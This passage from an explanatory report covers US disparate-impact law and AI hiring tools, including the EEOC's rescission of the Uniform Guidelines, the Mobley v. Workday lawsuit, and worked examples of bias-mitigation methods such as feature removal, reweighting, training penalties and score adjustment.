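Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a July 1 reply by a group of former EEOC officials, including two former chairs. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive, and that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate-impact provisions for decades without finding a constitutional conflict. They also criticise the opinion for relying on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. They warn that the opinion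 would let employers use AI screening tools without validating them against job requirements.

The former officials have the stronger textual argument because the 1991 amendment explicitly requires the employer to prove job-relatedness. The constitutional question is harder to predict because the Supreme Court has not decided it. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) notes that the opinion binds federal agencies, but it does not bind the courts.

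Agencies acted quickly on the Justice Department's opinion. The US Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for federal hiring, cited it when announcing the removal of the Guidelines from its regulations, effective July 31. The EEOC then approved a final rule rescinding the Guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported on December 9. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) gives the vote as 2–1 on December 8.

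The rescission does not repeal disparate-impact liability, which is in the statute. Applicants can still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. The National Law Review article points out that employers must still defend themselves but no longer have an agreed method for doing it. It leaves open whether judges will still find the Guidelines' validation principles persuasive. They may well, because the principles reflect decades of research and court decisions, and the *Standards* and SIOP's *Principles* offer similar advice.

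As of July, the EEOC planned for the rescission to take effect in January 2027. It was handling the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements in a separate proposal, which needed public comment. These requirements matter for research on bias because they make employers keep the data needed for comparisons by race and sex.

On the same day as the reported vote on the Guidelines, the commission voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their employees' race, ethnicity and sex each year. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, objected that this would make discrimination harder to prove, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The reports covered employees but not applicants, so nobody could calculate an impact ratio from them, but they helped investigators decide which companies to examine.

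### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, began in 2023 as a proposed class action. It targets the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that use its screening tools. The plaintiffs allege that the software discriminated against Black applicants, women and people over 40.

On June 22, 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to their lawsuit against Workday to go ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to people outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday denies the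 allegations and says its software considers only qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

One surviving claim closely resembles an allegation of construct contamination. The plaintiffs say the software violates the Americans with Disabilities Act by rejecting people for "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. A gap caused by cancer treatment is not evidence of someone's skill as an accountant. To show measurement bias, the plaintiffs would need evidence that the software gives lower scores to equally skilled people with such gaps. In June the court decided only that the claims could proceed, so its ruling does not show whether the software does this.

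### Removing features that reveal the subgroup

Developers can reduce unequal selection rates by changing the features, the training data, the training objective or the final scores. Each method can narrow a gap even if nobody knows what caused it, so the same method may improve one score and worsen another.

The simplest method is to delete features that predict subgroup membership. This works if the deleted feature is contamination. For example, if recording quality had been a separate feature in the earlier interview model, deleting it would have closed the 0.2 gap between the groups and raised the correlation with performance from 0.93 to 1.

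In the example of the phone technicians whose performance is 0.5A + 0.5B, A is knowledge and B is patience. Group 2 averages 0.4 lower on knowledge, the groups are equally patient, and the company measures both qualities perfectly. The score has neither measurement bias nor predictive bias. If the company selects the top half of applicants, it takes 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 2, so the impact ratio is just under 0.80.

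Knowledge is the only feature that reveals the subgroup. Deleting it raises the ratio to 1 but makes the score deficient. The score's correlation with performance falls from 1 to 0.71, and the average performance of the people selected falls from 0.47 to 0.30, on a scale where group 1's average is 0. Deleting knowledge also introduces predictive bias. The score predicts equal performance for both groups, but group 2 performs 0.2 lower, so the score overpredicts group 2's performance by 0.1 and underpredicts group 1's by 0.1.

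Deleting race or sex usually achieves little because other features carry the same information. When Booth and colleagues removed every feature that revealed gender from their video-interview model, the accuracy gap disappeared, but the correlation with ratings fell by about a sixth. Leaving out voice and facial data roughly halved the gap and barely reduced accuracy. These results suggest that developers should remove whole sources of data that add little accuracy before deleting individual features.

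### Reweighting the training data

A developer can instead keep every feature and change how much each training example counts. One common formula gives each person the weight

weight = (share in the subgroup × share with the label) / share with both

Suppose a company has 100 employees in each of two groups, and supervisors rated 60 of group 1 and 40 of group 2 as good. An employee rated good in group 2 gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and one rated good in group 1 gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83. After weighting, each group has a weighted total of 50 employees rated good, so knowing someone's group no longer helps the model predict the label.

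Reweighting the data to equalise men's and women's ratings removes a particular kind of contamination. The earlier conscientiousness model inferred a speaker's sex from vocal pitch and scored men 0.25 higher than women with the same rating. Reweighting eliminates that difference, and the gap between men's and women's average scores shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

The remaining 0.25 comes from the content of people's answers, which reweighting does not affect. If the ratings were accurate, the new model has a predictive bias that the old one lacked. Men's ratings are 0.5 higher on average, but the model predicts a difference of only 0.25, so it overpredicts women's ratings by 0.125 and underpredicts men's by the same amount. In that case, the model treats equally conscientious men and women alike but has predictive bias, which is the conflict that Millsap described.

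Reweighting does not add deficiency, because the model keeps all its information. But reweighting can't correct individual labels. If supervisors underrated 20 good employees in group 2, reweighting compensates by counting other people in the group more heavily, while the model is still trained to predict that those 20 are poor employees.

Large weights also make a model less stable. If only five of a client's 50 positive examples are Black, and the developer counts each of them five times, one person's unusual game session affects the model as much as five unweighted sessions would. Balancing the data also does not guarantee equal accuracy, as the possible accuracy gap in Booth and colleagues' matched sample suggests.

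### Penalising the gap during training

Training normally minimises prediction error. A developer can add a penalty for the difference between groups:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (gap in average scores)²

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gap matters. For the technicians, the error of a score with weight a on knowledge and the correct weight of 0.5 on patience grows with (a − 0.5)², and the gap is 0.4a. Minimising the total gives

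a = 0.5 / (1 + 0.16λ)

so a higher penalty moves the weight on knowledge towards zero.

| λ | Weight on knowledge | Correlation with performance | Impact ratio, top half selected | Impact ratio, top tenth selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 6.25 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Halving the weight on knowledge narrows the gap in selection rates while reducing the correlation by only 0.05 and the average performance of the top half from 0.47 to 0.44. Narrowing the gap further lowers both much more, and the last row is the same as deleting knowledge altogether. An employer that selects one applicant in ten needs a far stronger penalty to satisfy the four-fifths rule than one that selects half.

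In this example, the penalty makes a sound score worse by giving a relevant quality too little weight. When the label is biased, the penalty improves the score. Suppose interviewers mark applicants down for a strong accent, skill is equal in both groups, and accent is one of the features. Without a penalty, the model learns to subtract points for the accent to match the interviewers' ratings. A penalty reduces the subtraction, so the scores match the ratings less closely but measure skill more accurately. The developer would see only the weaker match and might report it as a loss of validity.

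A loss of accuracy therefore matters only if the label is right. If an employer doubts its ratings, changing the outcome the model is trained to predict is a more direct remedy than adding a penalty.

Constraints applied during training may also fail to hold among actual applicants. Pymetrics constrained its models this way, and 82 positions still had adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues did not investigate why, but sampling error could account for some of it. If a developer checks a model on 50 Black people and half of them pass, the standard error of that rate is 7 percentage points. If half of a much larger white sample also passes, the observed ratio of the two rates is 1.0, but the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3. The people who apply for a particular job may also differ from those in the developer's sample. For both reasons,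 a model that met the constraint in training still has to be checked on each position's applicants.

### Adjusting scores afterwards

The last method changes the model's output without changing the model, by adding points for one group, ranking people only within their own group, or using separate cut-offs. It can produce any impact ratio the employer wants.

If the technicians' employer took the top half of each group, the average performance of the people it selected would fall only slightly, from 0.470 to 0.464. Deleting knowledge also gives a ratio of 1 but lowers the average to 0.30. Separate cut-offs do better because the employer still uses everything it knows about the people within each group.

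But an adjustment by group doesn't remove contamination. In the interview example, adding 0.2 to every score in group 2 makes up for that group's poorer recordings on average, but someone in group 2 with an excellent recording gets 0.2 points too many, and someone in group 1 with a terrible one still loses points. The correlation within each group stays at 0.93. The adjustment also doesn't make the scores more deficient, so it changes only the gap between the groups.

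US law forbids adjusting test scores by group for the groups that Title VII protects. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service reported General Aptitude Test Battery results to employers as percentiles within each racial group, so people of different races with the same raw score received different percentiles. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 ended the practice by making it illegal to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban applies even when the adjustment would make predictions more accurate, as adding 0.4 points to group 2's scores did for the technicians' original quiz.

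With the three earlier methods, by contrast, the finished model applies the same formula to every applicant, and the developer needs to know people's race or sex only while building it. The ban predates these methods and does not mention them, so their legal position is less certain. An employer could defend removing an irrelevant feature as an improvement to the test. A penalty tuned until a racial gap reaches a target is harder to defend, especially under the current EEOC. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that a company breaks the law if demographic data even partly motivates its employment decisions.

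The ban rules out the adjustment that loses the least accuracy for a given impact ratio, and leaves employers with methods that change the score for everyone. The safest of these is to improve the measurement. When the technicians' company used only its knowledge quiz and group 2 was more patient, adding a good measure of patience would have closed the gap in scores and made the predictions more accurate. This works only when the lower-scoring group does relatively well on the missing quality. If the groups had been equally patient, the better score would still have had an impact ratio of about 0.80.
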